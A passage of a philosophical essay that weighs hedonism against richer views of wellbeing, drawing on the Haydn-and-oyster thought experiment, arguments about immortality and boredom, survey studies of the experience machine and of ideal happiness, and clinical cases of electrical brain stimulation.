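The formula also implies that a faint pleasure can outweigh an intense one if it lasts long enough. J. M. E. McTaggart, a British philosopher who taught Moore, accepted this result in the second volume of *The Nature of Existence* (1927). He compared a million years of human life, with as much knowledge, virtue, love and pleasure as anyone could want, with an "oyster-like" life that has very little consciousness and a very slight excess of pleasure over pain. He held that the oyster-like life would be better if it lasted long enough, and that with more time it would become a million times better.

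McTaggart thought that many kinds of things, not only pleasure, could make a person's state good, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John M. E. McTaggart*. He argued that only conscious beings and their states are good or bad in themselves. Since a universe isn't a conscious being, he thought that calling it good could only be a way of referring to the value inside it. He measured that value by its total, and so accepted what Parfit later called the Repugnant Conclusion. He expected some moralists to feel repugnance but saw no reason to think that the feeling would be right.

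But McTaggart also believed that a certain amount of love is worth more than any amount of any other good, because only love can keep adding value without approaching a ceiling. An oyster that feels only pleasure could then never overtake a life with that much love. His claim that the oyster would eventually overtake the million-year life can therefore hold only if that life contains much less love than the threshold. So even McTaggart limited how much value faint pleasure could add up to, although he set the limit extremely high.

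In Roger Crisp's version, from *Mill on Utilitarianism* (1997; reprinted in BLTC Research's *Haydn and the Oyster*), you are a soul in heaven, and an angel offers you a choice between the life of the composer Joseph Haydn and that of an oyster. Haydn will write wonderful music, succeed in his own lifetime, be cheerful and popular, and die at 77. The oyster will feel only a mild sensual pleasure, like floating very drunk in a warm bath. When you ask for Haydn, the angel says the oyster life has gone unclaimed for a long time and offers to make it as long as you like.

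*Utilitarianism Wins Outright Part 32*, a blog post that recommends choosing the oyster's life, supposes that Haydn gets 100,000 units of welfare a day and the oyster 0.1. On those figures, the oyster's total welfare overtakes Haydn's after 77 million years, and its lead keeps growing forever.

Kraut lists several ways to deny that a long enough oyster life would be better than Haydn's. One is that an oyster has no idea of itself as lasting, so it has something good now and something good tomorrow but never accumulates a better life. This may keep the oyster's life from surpassing Haydn's, but it doesn't stop a universe of hedonium from being best on the total view, which adds up good moments whether or not they belong to the same life. Another reply is that the oyster's pleasure stops being good for it after a while, or that each day adds less and the total approaches a ceiling. These last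 two ideas treat pleasure as a satiable or bounded value within a single life.

Kraut prefers to say that some goods are of a higher order, so enough of them is better than any amount of lower goods. In his analogy, a student who writes a few A papers is a better student than one who writes any number of C papers. He gives no further explanation because he thinks anyone who has known both a pleasant taste and the great goods of human life can tell which are higher. But the analogy assumes what it should show. We grade students by how well they write, not how much, whereas McTaggart claimed that the amount counts.

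A hedonist could also try to argue that Haydn's life is better. John Stuart Mill held that pleasures differ in quality as well as quantity, and Saunders, in *J. S. Mill's Conception of Utility*, argues that this helps Mill with both the oyster and the experience machine. Saunders compares pleasure to wine, where people trade quality against quantity, and denies that Mill had to rank higher pleasures above any amount of lower ones. But if more pleasure can always make up for lower quality, a long enough oyster life will still be better than Haydn's. To prefer Haydn's life however long the oyster lives, a hedonist has to say that, past some point, more pleasure no longer makes up for lower quality.

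### From Haydn to the oyster in small steps

The same blog post argues for the oyster from three principles, adapting an argument by the philosopher Michael Huemer.

1. A life becomes better if every day of it improves and more good days follow at the end.
2. One life is better than another if it has a million times the average welfare and a million times the total, spread more equally.
3. If *A* is better than *B*, and *B* is better than *C*, then *A* is better than *C*.

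We can raise each of Haydn's days from 100,000 units to 100,010, then add an immense number of barely good days until his average falls below a ten-millionth of a unit. By the first principle, this long life is better than his actual life. But the oyster's average of 0.1 is over a million times higher, its welfare is perfectly equal over time, and if it lives long enough, its total will be a million times higher too. By the second principle, the oyster's life is better than Haydn's long life, and so by the third it is better than his actual one.

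A reader replied that the post had only shown that four plausible claims, including the claim that Haydn's life is better, are inconsistent. The reader argued that a reasonable person would give up the least plausible one, and chose the second principle. That principle does look vulnerable. If "welfare" means pleasure, only a hedonist has to accept it. If "welfare" means everything that is good for someone, the claim that the oyster has a million times as much assumes that its small goods add up without limit. The first principle isn't obvious either. Someone who agrees with Velleman about the shape of a life might think that trillions of years of near-nothing would spoil Haydn's.

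The post also describes a gradual route from Haydn's life to the oyster's. A life of 87 years at 95,000 units of pleasure a day seems better than one of 77 years at 100,000, and 150 years at 90,000 seems better still. Repeating such trades eventually leads to the oyster. Anyone who prefers Haydn's life must reject a trade somewhere, though each one gives up only a little daily pleasure for many more years. The same reader suggested that some losses are larger, because at some point the creature stops being aware of itself and so loses more than a few units of pleasure.

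In *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?*, Parfit (2016) responds to a similar argument about populations by claiming that the values of very different things are only imprecisely comparable. Being a fairly successful writer might be no worse than being a doctor, and being a doctor no worse than being a slightly more successful writer. Yet being the fairly successful writer is worse than being the slightly more successful one. A series of changes can therefore avoid any loss at each step and still end in something worse. Applied to the oyster, this means that some steps are neither improvements nor losses, so not every step is an improvement even if there is no sharp line between higher and lower goods.

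Hedonists instead attribute the preference for Haydn to people's poor grasp of large numbers. Huemer, whom the post quotes, tells a joke about an astronomer who mentions in a lecture that the sun will burn out in five billion years. A frightened listener is relieved to hear the figure again, having thought it was five million. People also underestimate how fast small quantities add up. A sheet of paper a thousandth of an inch thick, folded in half fifty times, would be about 18 million miles thick. If we can't feel the difference between a million years and a billion, our indifference to the oyster's extra aeons is weak evidence about their value.

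Parfit grants that we may be unable to imagine such numbers, but says people reject the conclusion because they believe no number would be enough, a belief they can understand without picturing any particular number. But understanding a belief doesn't make it reliable, so a better test uses small numbers. If the warm bath is a fifth as pleasant as Haydn's life but lasts 770 years, ten times as long as his, it contains twice as much pleasure. Someone who would still choose to be Haydn isn't confused by numbers too large to imagine, and must either care about something besides pleasure or doubt that the bath would stay pleasant for seven centuries.

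### Whether an endless life must become tedious

Unlike the oyster, a person might get bored. In "The Makropulos Case" (1973), the philosopher Bernard Williams discussed Elina Makropulos, a character from a play by Karel Čapek. Her father, a court physician, tested an elixir of life on her in the sixteenth century. By the time of the play she is 342 years old and has been 42 for three hundred years. She has become cold and indifferent to everything. She refuses another dose and dies.

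Williams thought that anyone who still had what he called categorical desires had reason to avoid death. These are desires that give people a reason to stay alive, such as the wish to finish a book or see a child grow up. People want other things, such as a comfortable bed, only on the assumption that they will be alive. He argued that an endless life is worth wanting only if the person who wants it would be the one living it, and the life would make sense in terms of the aims that person has now.

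He thought that no endless life could meet both conditions. If my character stays much the same, I will eventually have done everything that could matter to someone like me, and I will get bored. If my character keeps changing so that new desires replace the old ones, the person enjoying that life in the distant future will have aims that mean nothing to me, so I have no clear reason to look forward to it as mine.

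John Martin Fischer, in "Why Immortality Is Not So Bad" (1994), questioned the first half of the dilemma. He argued that only some pleasures lose their appeal once a person has had them. Someone who climbs a mountain only to prove that they can overcome a fear of heights, for example, has no reason to climb it again. But people keep returning to good food, sex, music, prayer and meditation. Fischer thought that a suitable mixture of these pleasures, with enough time between them, could remain attractive forever. He also thought that an endless life would not have to be free of boredom to be worth living, since people already put up with a good deal of it.

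Lisa Bortolotti and Yujin Nagasawa, in "Immortality without Boredom" (2009), drew on psychology to distinguish situational boredom, a reaction to a particular monotonous task, from habitual boredom, in which a person finds nothing interesting. Elina's boredom is habitual. They argued that this kind of boredom doesn't come from having done too many things, so a very long life needn't produce it.

This shows that Williams was wrong to claim that tedium is inevitable, but it gives us little reason to predict that immortals would be happy. The psychologists' subjects, like Fischer's lovers of food and music, have had only a few decades to get tired of anything.

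The second half of the dilemma also seems too strict. Few adults care about the things they wanted at five, yet a five-year-old has good reason to want to grow up. If changes come gradually, and a person has reason to welcome each one when it happens, a distant stage of life might be worth reaching even if it seems strange to them now. Forgetting could also help, since someone who had lost all memory of a symphony after a thousand years could enjoy discovering it again.

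Williams's dilemma matters less to someone who wants the most pleasure. On the total view, more people can make up for shorter lives, so replacing people before they get bored need not reduce total pleasure. The dilemma applies to futures that try to increase pleasure by prolonging human lives. It doesn't apply to hedonium, which has no character or categorical desires to exhaust.

### Editing out boredom

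People with enough control over their own minds might not need to choose between tedium and change. *Utopic Nightmares*, an essay on a discussion site, proposes that a technologically perfect society could remove boredom from the human mind, or let people decide when to feel it. Boredom was useful to our ancestors and still drives scientific progress, but it would serve no purpose once further progress could no longer improve anyone's life. The essay also considers the objection that full control over our emotions would remove the unpredictability that makes life exciting, and replies that we could edit our need for unpredictability too.

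In the essay, a society that wanted the best for every child would give each of them the ideal body and upbringing, so they would all grow up identical in body and mind. The author was horrified by this, but suspects that anyone from the distant past would also be horrified by the present.

Several readers thought that such editing would be a loss. One said that losing the desire to learn would be morally repugnant and that an unchanging or endlessly repeating existence would amount to death. Actual death, in this reader's view, would be better than taking a drug that made its user infinitely happy forever. The same reader doubted that the edit would ever be necessary, because mathematics can't run out of problems. For example, no single procedure can calculate every "busy beaver" number, which measures how long a program of a given size can run before it stops, so finding more of them will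 keep requiring new ideas. In his essays on "Fun Theory", Yudkowsky also looks for ways to keep a very long life interesting. Williams would probably have answered that an inexhaustible subject only helps someone who stays interested in it.

If the only trouble with an endless life is that boredom feels bad, editing out the feeling fully answers the objection. But boredom can also be a sign that an activity has stopped giving us anything new. Removing the feeling wouldn't change that, just as a person who feels no pain can still burn a hand. Williams anticipated this when he pointed out that people can fail to be bored because they don't notice or reflect enough, and that one could keep an immortal content at every moment by removing any awareness of other possibilities.

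After the edit, a woman who has listened to the same quartet a million times no longer finds repetition unpleasant. She still remembers the earlier performances, can judge whether she is learning anything, and knows what else she could be doing. She puts the record on again. Her contentment is some evidence that her life is going well, because she could have noticed if it weren't. If the engineers had also removed her memory of the earlier performances and her ability to compare this evening with any other way of spending it, her contentment would be evidence only that the edit worked.

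The edits that produce hedonium would be of the second kind, since the ability to look for something better uses resources that could go into pleasure. Losing that ability doesn't prove that anything is missing. A hedonist will say that there is nothing to notice and that the ability was only a means to feeling better. But the edited mind's satisfaction can't show whether the hedonist is right, so a designer would have to get the answer right before removing the ability to question it.

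### What people picture when they picture bliss

Hedonists argue that our reactions to these cases are distorted by worries from ordinary life, as well as by large numbers. Anyone who withdrew into a tank today would be neglecting their family and trusting strangers to keep the machine running. A philosopher can stipulate that these problems don't arise, but readers may still feel them. Huemer suspects that something similar happens when we imagine a uniform, mildly pleasant life. We think of how bored we would be, and how damaged a person would have to be to have nothing else going on, so a slightly good life seems bad. Surveys have since found that people are reluctant to enter the machine partly because they prefer the life they already have.

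A reader of Yudkowsky's essay suggested another explanation. People who seek only their own happiness tend to be less happy than people who seek something else. If so, a distaste for pursuing happiness alone would be useful even if happiness were the only good. Despite his oyster example, Crisp (2006) later argued in *Hedonism reconsidered* that hedonism deserves to be taken more seriously. He traces its decline to two objections, the experience machine and the charge that it is a philosophy fit for swine.

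Boredom and mental damage may well distort our view of the oyster, but they have less to do with a machine that supplies a rich and varied life. Another thought experiment removes the chooser by comparing two galaxies whose inhabitants have exactly the same experiences, moment by moment. In one they have real friends, and in the other each floats alone in a tank with imaginary ones. Nobody has to leave a family behind or trust an operator, and nobody in either galaxy will ever know the difference. A hedonist has to call the galaxies equally good, and if the first still seems better to us, a fear of plugging in isn't the reason.

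Hedonists can say that even this judgement is a habit, formed in a world where real friends are usually more useful than imaginary ones. That may be true, but the same kind of explanation fits our attachment to pleasure, which presumably evolved because it made our ancestors eat and mate. If we should distrust our love of truth or friendship because it arose from being useful, hedonists need a further reason to trust the thought that pleasure is good. Many say that we know this directly by feeling pleasure, but although that may well show that pleasure is good, it can't show that nothing else is.

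Suppose Haydn's life has gone to somebody else, and the angel offers a choice between the oyster's life and never existing. Many people who would have chosen Haydn's life over the oyster's would now accept the oyster's, since it is pleasant and harms nobody. Preferring a richer life to a simple pleasure is a reason to deny that hedonium would be the best use of a galaxy, but not a reason to think an empty galaxy would be better.

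## What people choose when nothing limits them

Yudkowsky refused the discovery pill, but Stock would apparently have taken it. Psychologists have since asked thousands of people similar questions.

In *How much is enough in a perfect world?*, Hornsey, Bain and colleagues (2018) surveyed 2,392 people in nine regions, and then 5,650 people in 27 countries. They asked each person to choose an ideal level of happiness, pleasure, freedom, health and self-esteem on scales from 0 to 100. Participants could also write down any IQ and any lifespan, including "forever".

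In the first study, the average ideals were mostly between 70 and 80. More than a third of participants chose 100 for health, but fewer than one in ten did so for happiness. The average ideal IQ was about 123, after the researchers reduced a few enormous answers to 228. The median ideal lifespan was 90 years with normal ageing and 120 with a pill that guaranteed eternal youth, though 29.3 percent of people who imagined taking the pill chose to live forever.

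The researchers expected more moderate ideals in what they called holistic cultures, where Buddhism, Confucianism, Hinduism, Jainism or Taoism is the main influence. These traditions teach that good and bad depend on each other, that circumstances keep changing and that each person is part of a larger whole. The first study included China, Hong Kong, India and Japan in this group, and the second added South Korea and Singapore.

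| | Holistic cultures | Other cultures |
|---|---|---|
| Average ideal for the five goods, first study | 74 | 80 |
| Average ideal for the five goods, second study | 72 | 78 |
| Average ideal IQ, first study | 118 | 127 |
| Average ideal IQ, second study | 125 | 128 |
| Median ideal lifespan, both studies | 85 | 90 |
| Median ideal lifespan with eternal youth, both studies | 100 | 150 |

The tendency of people in some countries to avoid the ends of a scale can't fully explain the differences between the groups, because the questions about IQ and lifespan had no scale. People in the Philippines and Indonesia, which the researchers did not class as holistic, also chose some of the highest ideals. The differences between the groups were modest, and some national figures changed considerably between the two studies. When people imagined having eternal youth, the median lifespan they chose rose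 from 150 years to 500 in Peru but fell from about 200 to 120 in China. The researchers also didn't measure how holistically anyone thought, so the cause of the differences remains uncertain.

### Why anyone would stop at 75

The wording of the happiness question probably lowered the answers. Respondents said how much "happiness and sadness" they would choose to experience, and the top score of 100 meant "only happiness, no sadness ever". Anyone who wanted to be able to grieve for a friend had to choose less than 100, however happy they wanted to be the rest of the time. So the low scores are evidence that people want some sadness, but they don't measure how intense people would like their happiness to be.

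The health question had no such complication, since 100 meant "completely healthy". Yet most people chose less, and it is hard to see what they expected to gain from being slightly ill. Some may have felt that asking for perfection was greedy, or doubted that anyone could have it. If so, the same attitudes probably lowered the scores for happiness and pleasure.

A real preference for 75 over 100 means that the last 25 points of happiness would make life worse, perhaps by crowding out something else the person cares about. If happiness above 75 simply added nothing, someone who could have 100 without giving anything up would have no reason to turn it down. But the survey had no question about whether people thought 100 would be worse than their ideal or merely unnecessary, so we can't tell from the results which view they held.

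The lifespan answers are also hard to interpret. People asked about eternal youth weren't told whether anyone else would get the pill, so a person who chose 120 years may have been imagining life after their partner and children had died. Many people also seem to have started from what is normal and added a little. The median of 90 was slightly above actual life expectancy, and the IQ question came with a diagram that labelled 130 as "above average" and 160 as "exceptionally gifted". If people usually lived to 200, the median ideal might well be 220.

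### Starting inside the machine

Researchers have also tested Nozick's prediction that people would refuse to enter the experience machine. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) gave the original scenario to 79 first-year students, and 66 of them (84 percent) chose reality.

Some students' reasons broke the rules of the thought experiment. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, 34 percent of those who chose reality ignored something they had been told, for example by worrying that the machine might malfunction. Another 10 percent seemed to have added something of their own, such as finding the machine scary. Excluding these answers leaves about 37 students who chose reality and 13 who chose the machine.

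Even the students who followed the rules might simply have preferred things as they were. Psychologists call an irrational preference of this kind status quo bias. To test for it, the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked undergraduates to imagine learning that they had spent their whole lives in a machine and could now unplug. People who refuse Nozick's machine because they care about reality should want to leave this one, while those who refuse because they dislike change should want to stay.

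The Chronicle of Higher Education reports that 54 percent of students chose to leave when they knew nothing about their real life. Only 13 percent chose to leave when they would wake up in a maximum-security prison, and 50 percent when they would wake up as a multimillionaire artist in Monaco. In another version, students learned that their real life was nothing like the one they knew, and 59 percent stayed.

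The Monaco version is the best evidence of attachment to a familiar life, because half the students stayed even though leaving offered reality and, presumably, more pleasure. The prison version is much weaker evidence, since anyone who cares about pleasure has a good reason to avoid prison, but the encyclopedia gives the prison version's 13 percent as the general result of reversing the scenario. All these figures are also rough, because De Brigard had at most about 24 students per version, and the 13 percent was only three people.

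Weijers then tried to remove the bias in stages. 16 percent of students had chosen Nozick's machine. Removing distracting details raised the figure by 16 percentage points, and asking students to choose for a stranger instead of themselves added 12 more. In the final version, the stranger, Boris, has already spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, so neither option is the status quo. About 55 percent thought he should choose the machine. Weijers concluded that this version gives no strong evidence for or against theories that only experiences matter.

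But nearly all of Boris's best experiences had happened in the machine, and nearly all of his worst in reality. In *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, Rowland (2017) pointed out that someone could value reality for its own sake and still think that so much extra pleasure outweighed it. When Rowland rewrote the story so that both lives would be equally happy, 73 of 81 people said Boris should choose reality.

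According to the encyclopedia, this study is badly flawed because participants couldn't answer that the two lives were equally good. That seems too harsh, since Rowland also asked them to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 said that it made no difference. A more serious problem is that participants could choose reality without giving up any pleasure, so even someone who is 95 percent sure that only pleasure matters would have a reason to choose it. Rowland's result therefore suggests that most people give reality some weight, but possibly very little. In Weijers's version, a large difference in pleasure outweighed reality for slightly more than half the students.

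The philosopher Basil Smith offered another explanation of De Brigard's results, suggesting that the students who stayed in the machine may have wanted to keep the people and places they knew, which isn't irrational. In *There's No Place Like Home*, Weijers (2019) later tested how much relationships matter. Of 140 Americans offered a place in a very enjoyable machine, 42 percent thought accepting would be best for them. Another 101 read that all their family and friends had already entered their own machines and could no longer be contacted. Of these, 68 percent would accept.

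Weijers took this to mean that people care less about reality itself than about continuing their relationships. A simpler, hedonist explanation is that reality would be lonely after everyone had left, so the second group was comparing the machine with a less pleasant life.

In an exploratory analysis of the first group, *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers, 2018) found that people were more likely to accept if they were interested in virtual reality or had felt depressed in the past week. Weijers tested many factors without correcting for their number, so either link could be a coincidence. The link with depression would make sense, though, because unhappy people give up less pleasure by leaving reality.

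People are also more willing to take a pill that changes how they feel than to enter an experience machine. The encyclopedia reports that when the philosophers Hindriks and Douven offered people these options, 29 percent accepted the machine and 53 percent accepted the pill. The pill doesn't change what people perceive, so they can go on seeing their real friends and doing their real work. Their feelings may no longer suit what is happening to them, but many people seem to mind that less than losing touch with the world.

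De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, still argues that status quo bias and a dislike of risk may explain why people refuse the experience machine. He also points to virtual worlds such as Second Life, where users find meaning in simulated experiences. But Second Life's other users are real people, so its appeal doesn't show that anyone would be satisfied with simulated friends.

Excluding De Brigard's prison version, the share of people who chose the machine in these studies ranged from about 10 to 68 percent, depending on the details. The machines could provide adventures, friendships and even occasional grief, so accepting one didn't mean agreeing to feel a single pleasure forever.

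### How many people, and how happy

A person who wouldn't enter the machine might still think a world with more happiness is better. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) reports nine experiments, with 5,776 people in the United States, on how people judge whole populations.

One experiment described a world of 1,000 people. Some always felt as if they were falling in love, and the rest as if they were being tortured. On average, participants thought about 75 percent of the people had to be happy for the world to be better than nothing. This doesn't prove that they gave extra weight to suffering, because torture may be more intense than falling in love. In a later experiment, the researchers described mild happiness and mild unhappiness and said they were equally intense. The average fell to about 62 percent. The most common answer was 51 percent, which is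 what a classical utilitarian would say, but most people still wanted a larger majority to be happy.

Most philosophers who discuss the question find it intuitive that creating a happy person makes the world neither better nor worse, but participants on average thought it made the world better. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant no change, their average rating for adding one extremely happy person was 5.6 in an empty world and 4.7 in a world of ten billion people with neutral lives. The lower rating in the populated world fits Hurka's idea that extra people matter less when there are already many. It also fits the average view, because one person hardly changes the average of ten billion.

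The researchers then asked people to choose between happy civilisations of different sizes. Each would last for millions of years, with several Earth-like planets and no overpopulation. Participants preferred 10,000 people to 1,000 and slightly preferred ten million to one million. But they slightly preferred one billion to ten billion, although the larger civilisation is better in every pair on the total view. The median ideal size was only 1.5 million.

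People may have been uneasy about crowds, despite the extra planets. They also became less keen on the larger civilisation as the numbers grew when everyone's life was neutral, so their response wasn't purely a judgement about the value of more happiness. When everyone was unhappy, participants preferred the smaller civilisation, and more strongly as the numbers grew. This counts against a theory on which the badness of suffering levels off, but it fits the proposal to put a ceiling on the value of good experiences and none on the badness of suffering.

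In another experiment, participants weighed total happiness against average happiness by comparing 1,000 people at +100, the highest level, with larger, less happy populations. They preferred 100,000 people at +90 and were roughly indifferent when the 100,000 were at +70. But they preferred the 1,000 to a billion people at +50, even though the billion had 500,000 times as much total happiness. They would presumably reject the Repugnant Conclusion too, since the happiness of each person in its enormous population is barely above zero. Participants told to think hard about their answers gave somewhat more weight to the total.

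None of this counts directly against hedonium, since if every mind in it were at +100, it would have the highest possible average as well as an enormous total. The preference for one billion happy people over ten billion is more of a problem for it, because the case for filling galaxies with bliss depends on more always being better.

Many people also seem to have found the questions hard to grasp. The median ideal size for a civilisation of unhappy people was 100, though one might have expected zero. In the experiment that set total against average, about a quarter of those recruited failed to identify level 0 as feeling neither good nor bad, even though the researchers had just explained it. In another experiment, only 47 percent recognised that 4,000 people at +60 have the same total happiness as 6,000 people at +40. The main results were the same whether or not the researchers included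 the people who made these mistakes.

Participants gave their strangest answers about a world of 1,000 people at −100, the worst suffering imaginable. They leaned towards thinking that adding another 1,000 people at −90 would make this world better, since it raises the average to −95. But when the researchers asked in general terms whether it was good to create people whose lives were not worth living but who would suffer less than the current average, participants said it was bad. About a third contradicted themselves in this way, probably because they were comparing the numbers more than the lives those numbers described.

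### What a majority can show

Even a clear and consistent majority could be wrong about what is good. Most people want to be rich, but that doesn't mean people who don't care about money are mistaken. The encyclopedia therefore favours a more cautious argument, that the best explanation for why so many people care about reality for its own sake is that it really is valuable. The strength of this argument depends on how good the other explanations are. Status quo bias can explain many of the refusals in Nozick's original case. It can't easily explain Rowland's 73 out of 81, since Boris had spent equal time in both places, but a hedonist can still attribute those answers to habit.

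How much the surveys matter also depends on what wellbeing is. If a life goes well when people get what they want, then someone who understands the options and wants some sadness is better off with some, and the answers are direct evidence about what is good for the respondents. If hedonism is true, respondents can be mistaken about what is good for them. A hedonist can say that those who chose 75 for pleasure underestimated how good 100 would be, just as people underestimate how much they will enjoy a party.

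Philosophers also make mistakes when they consider the experience machine. When the philosopher Guido Löhr gave several versions of it to philosophers and to other people, the philosophers were only slightly more consistent, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports. Of those who chose reality, 46 percent of the philosophers and 39 percent of the others misimagined the scenario or ignored its rules. One philosopher, for example, refused because his girlfriend would be sad.

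Majorities also differ from place to place. In the larger survey by Hornsey and colleagues, the average ideal for the five personal goods was 64 in South Korea and 84 in Mexico. If the best life is the same for everyone, at least one of these averages is a poor guide to it, though perhaps South Koreans are better off with less happiness and freedom than Mexicans.

Most adults have been ill or lost a friend, so their views on health and sadness draw on experience and deserve some weight. Very few have felt anything close to +100, which Caviola and colleagues defined as the best bliss imaginable, and nobody has felt it for a lifetime. Anyone who turns down such a life has to judge it by milder pleasures, most of which become tiring after a few hours.

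## Clinical evidence on very high pleasure

Doctors and scientists have sometimes tried to raise pleasure directly by stimulating the brain with electricity. They have done this to few people, most of them seriously ill, but those people could describe states that survey participants only imagine, and their doctors and families could see what happened to the rest of their lives.

### The lever and the dial

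The research began with rats. In *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area*, Olds and Milner (1954) reported that a current in certain parts of a rat's brain worked as a reward. Macmillan's *Lever pressing for electrical stimulation to the brain*, a textbook illustration, shows a rat receiving a brief pulse each time it presses a lever. Some of James Olds's rats pressed for 24 hours without rest, up to 5,000 times an hour. Olds called the places that produced this behaviour "pleasure centers".

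The psychiatrist Robert Heath, at Tulane University in New Orleans, gave human patients similar control over electrodes in their brains. One patient, whom Heath called B-19, was an unhappy man with a drug problem. The military had expelled him for homosexual tendencies, and Heath hoped the electrodes would help to "cure" him of being gay. According to the BBC's *The science of addiction*, B-19 pressed the button that turned on the current over 1,000 times a session. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge told the BBC that the current caused B-19 intense sexual arousal.

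*Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) describes a 48-year-old woman with an electrode in her thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. Surgeons had implanted it to relieve chronic pain, but it also gave her erotic sensations, and she could adjust the current herself. At worst she stimulated herself all day, neglecting her family and her hygiene. She developed an ulcer on the finger she used to turn the dial, and she tampered with the device to get a stronger current. Several times she begged others to limit her access to it, then demanded it back. In the last two years the report covers, she had frequent attacks of anxiety, felt detached from herself and did almost nothing. *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (Mind Hacks, 2008) quotes the case report.

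Someone in perfect bliss would hardly have anxiety attacks or ask other people to take the dial away, as happened in these cases. So the cases don't seem to show what a life of nothing but pleasure would be like, or that bliss is so good that a person who has it will give up everything else.

### Wanting without liking

Berridge's research suggests another reading. He distinguishes wanting a reward (the motivation to get it) from liking it (the pleasure of having it). The two usually occur together, but they depend on partly different brain systems, and one can increase without the other.

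To show this in animals, Berridge needed a measure of liking that didn't depend on how hard an animal would work. *Pleasures of the brain* (Berridge, 2003) describes the one he used, which was facial reactions to taste. Newborn babies smack their lips at sugar and grimace at bitter quinine, and rats make comparable movements of the tongue and mouth. Researchers can put a sweet solution straight into a rat's mouth and film its face.

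In the 1980s most scientists believed that the chemical dopamine produced the pleasure of rewards. Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, recall expecting that rats without dopamine would stop liking sugar. Rats that had lost 98 to 99 percent of the dopamine in the relevant regions no longer ate or drank voluntarily, but they still licked their lips normally when sugar reached their mouths. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue and eat more food, but they showed no sign of liking it more.

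Later studies found the same split in people. Patients with Parkinson's disease, who have too little dopamine, can be apathetic about food and still rate chocolate milkshakes as highly as anyone else. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* reports that L-DOPA, a drug that produces surges of dopamine, doesn't raise ordinary people's ratings of pleasure. In an experiment that Robinson and Berridge describe, cocaine users could press one button for a very weak dose of the drug or another for salt water. They felt nothing from either and said both were worthless, but they kept pressing the cocaine button more often.

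So 5,000 presses an hour are strong evidence that a rat wants the next pulse, but only weak evidence that it enjoyed the last one. *Pleasures of the brain* adds that an animal may also work for something because it removes an unpleasant state, which could partly explain the case of a woman with chronic pain. Heath's *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* (1963) had similarly concluded from two patients that people will stimulate their brains at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure. Berridge and Kringelbach (2015), in *Pleasure systems in the brain*, go further and suggest that the classic pleasure electrodes may not have produced pleasure at all. They trace liking to a few small "hotspots", where opioid drugs strengthen a rat's reactions to sugar. The same drugs weaken those reactions in nearby "coldspots".

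This would matter to anyone building hedonium. A designer who judged prototypes by how eagerly they sought more of their own state could mistake craving for pleasure and fill a galaxy with craving.

But wanting doesn't explain every effect of electrical brain stimulation. In *Acute Effects and the Dreamy State Evoked by Deep Brain Electrical Stimulation*, a man laughed and said he "could do this all day" while doctors stimulated his amygdala. *What's in a "Smile?"* describes a patient who smiled on one side of the face and became euphoric whenever current flowed near the nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward system, and whose euphoria ended when the current stopped. Neither patient could turn on the current themselves, so the evidence of pleasure is what they said and how they looked.

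### A patient who asked to be happier

*How Happy Is Too Happy?* (2012), by Matthis Synofzik, Thomas Schlaepfer and Joseph Fins, describes a patient with electrodes in the same region, the nucleus accumbens. He was a 33-year-old German man who had suffered for many years from severe obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety. A battery under his collarbone supplied the electrodes with a steady current. This treatment, deep brain stimulation, had worked rather well. *Can You Overdose on Happiness?*, an extract in Nautilus from a 2018 book by the science writer Lone Frank, describes what happened when the battery needed replacing.

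Synofzik, a neurologist in Tübingen, tried settings from 1 to 5 volts. At each setting, the patient rated his happiness and anxiety on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Setting | Happiness | Anxiety | His response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 volt | About 2 | 8 | Little change |
| 2 volts | 3 | 6 | Slightly better |
| 3 volts | Roughly normal | Roughly normal | Agreed to keep this setting |
| 4 volts | 10 | None | A huge smile; "like being high on drugs" |
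| 5 volts | No rating reported | 7 | "fantastic but a bit too much" |

Both men agreed to 3 volts, which would also make the $5,000 battery last longer. The next day, before going home, the patient asked Synofzik to turn the current up. He said he felt fine but needed to be a "little happier" in the coming weeks. Synofzik refused, saying that permanent rapture might not be healthy. He thought a person's moods should have room to rise and fall, and that good events should be able to feel good. The patient gave in and promised to return for check-ups, but he soon stopped coming and the doctors lost track of him.

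At 5 volts, almost all the anxiety he had felt at 1 volt returned. The ratings show that more current stopped being an improvement for him somewhere between 4 and 5 volts. They don't show that a person can have too much pleasure, because he was both ecstatic and frightened at 5 volts, and a hedonist can say that he was better off at 4, where he was happy and calm.

His request is more interesting because he had felt the top of the scale the day before and still asked for only a little more than normal. Hardly anyone in the surveys of ideal happiness could have known what the top felt like. He may have judged that a modest request was more likely to succeed. The stimulation may also have increased his wanting, but he had smiled and called the feeling wonderful in his own way, so it seems likely that he was asking for something he had enjoyed. Since Synofzik refused, nobody found out whether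 a month at a higher setting would have suited him.

### Why the doctors refused

The three doctors found no convincing argument that inducing happiness is wrong in itself, even in healthy people. Their objections to a higher setting were practical. Nobody had shown that it would benefit patients in the long run, the possible harms were severe, and the treatment was expensive, at about $20,000 for the device and another $50,000 to $100,000 for the operation and hospital care.

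They also said that doctors needn't exceed established therapeutic levels at a patient's request, just as patients don't decide how to set a pacemaker. Frank replies that few people understand heart rhythms, whereas everyone is an expert on their own mood. She is right that the comparison is weak, since doctors and patients agree on what a pacemaker should do, but this doctor and patient disagreed about the right level of happiness.

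People can lose that expertise, though. The doctors worried most that a small change in the settings could turn a good mood into mania, in which people become reckless and stop recognising that anything is wrong. *Persistence of Mania After Cessation of Stimulation Following Subthalamic Deep Brain Stimulation* describes a man whose electrodes treated movement problems. A week after he went home with a new setting, his family reported that he was preoccupied with gambling and constantly irritable. He refused to have the device adjusted. The police later stopped him for dangerous driving, and he threatened to kill his wife. Turning off the current brought back his movement problems at once, but the mania continued. Irritability and paranoia aren't pleasures, so his case is stronger evidence about the risks of stimulation than about the effects of being very happy.

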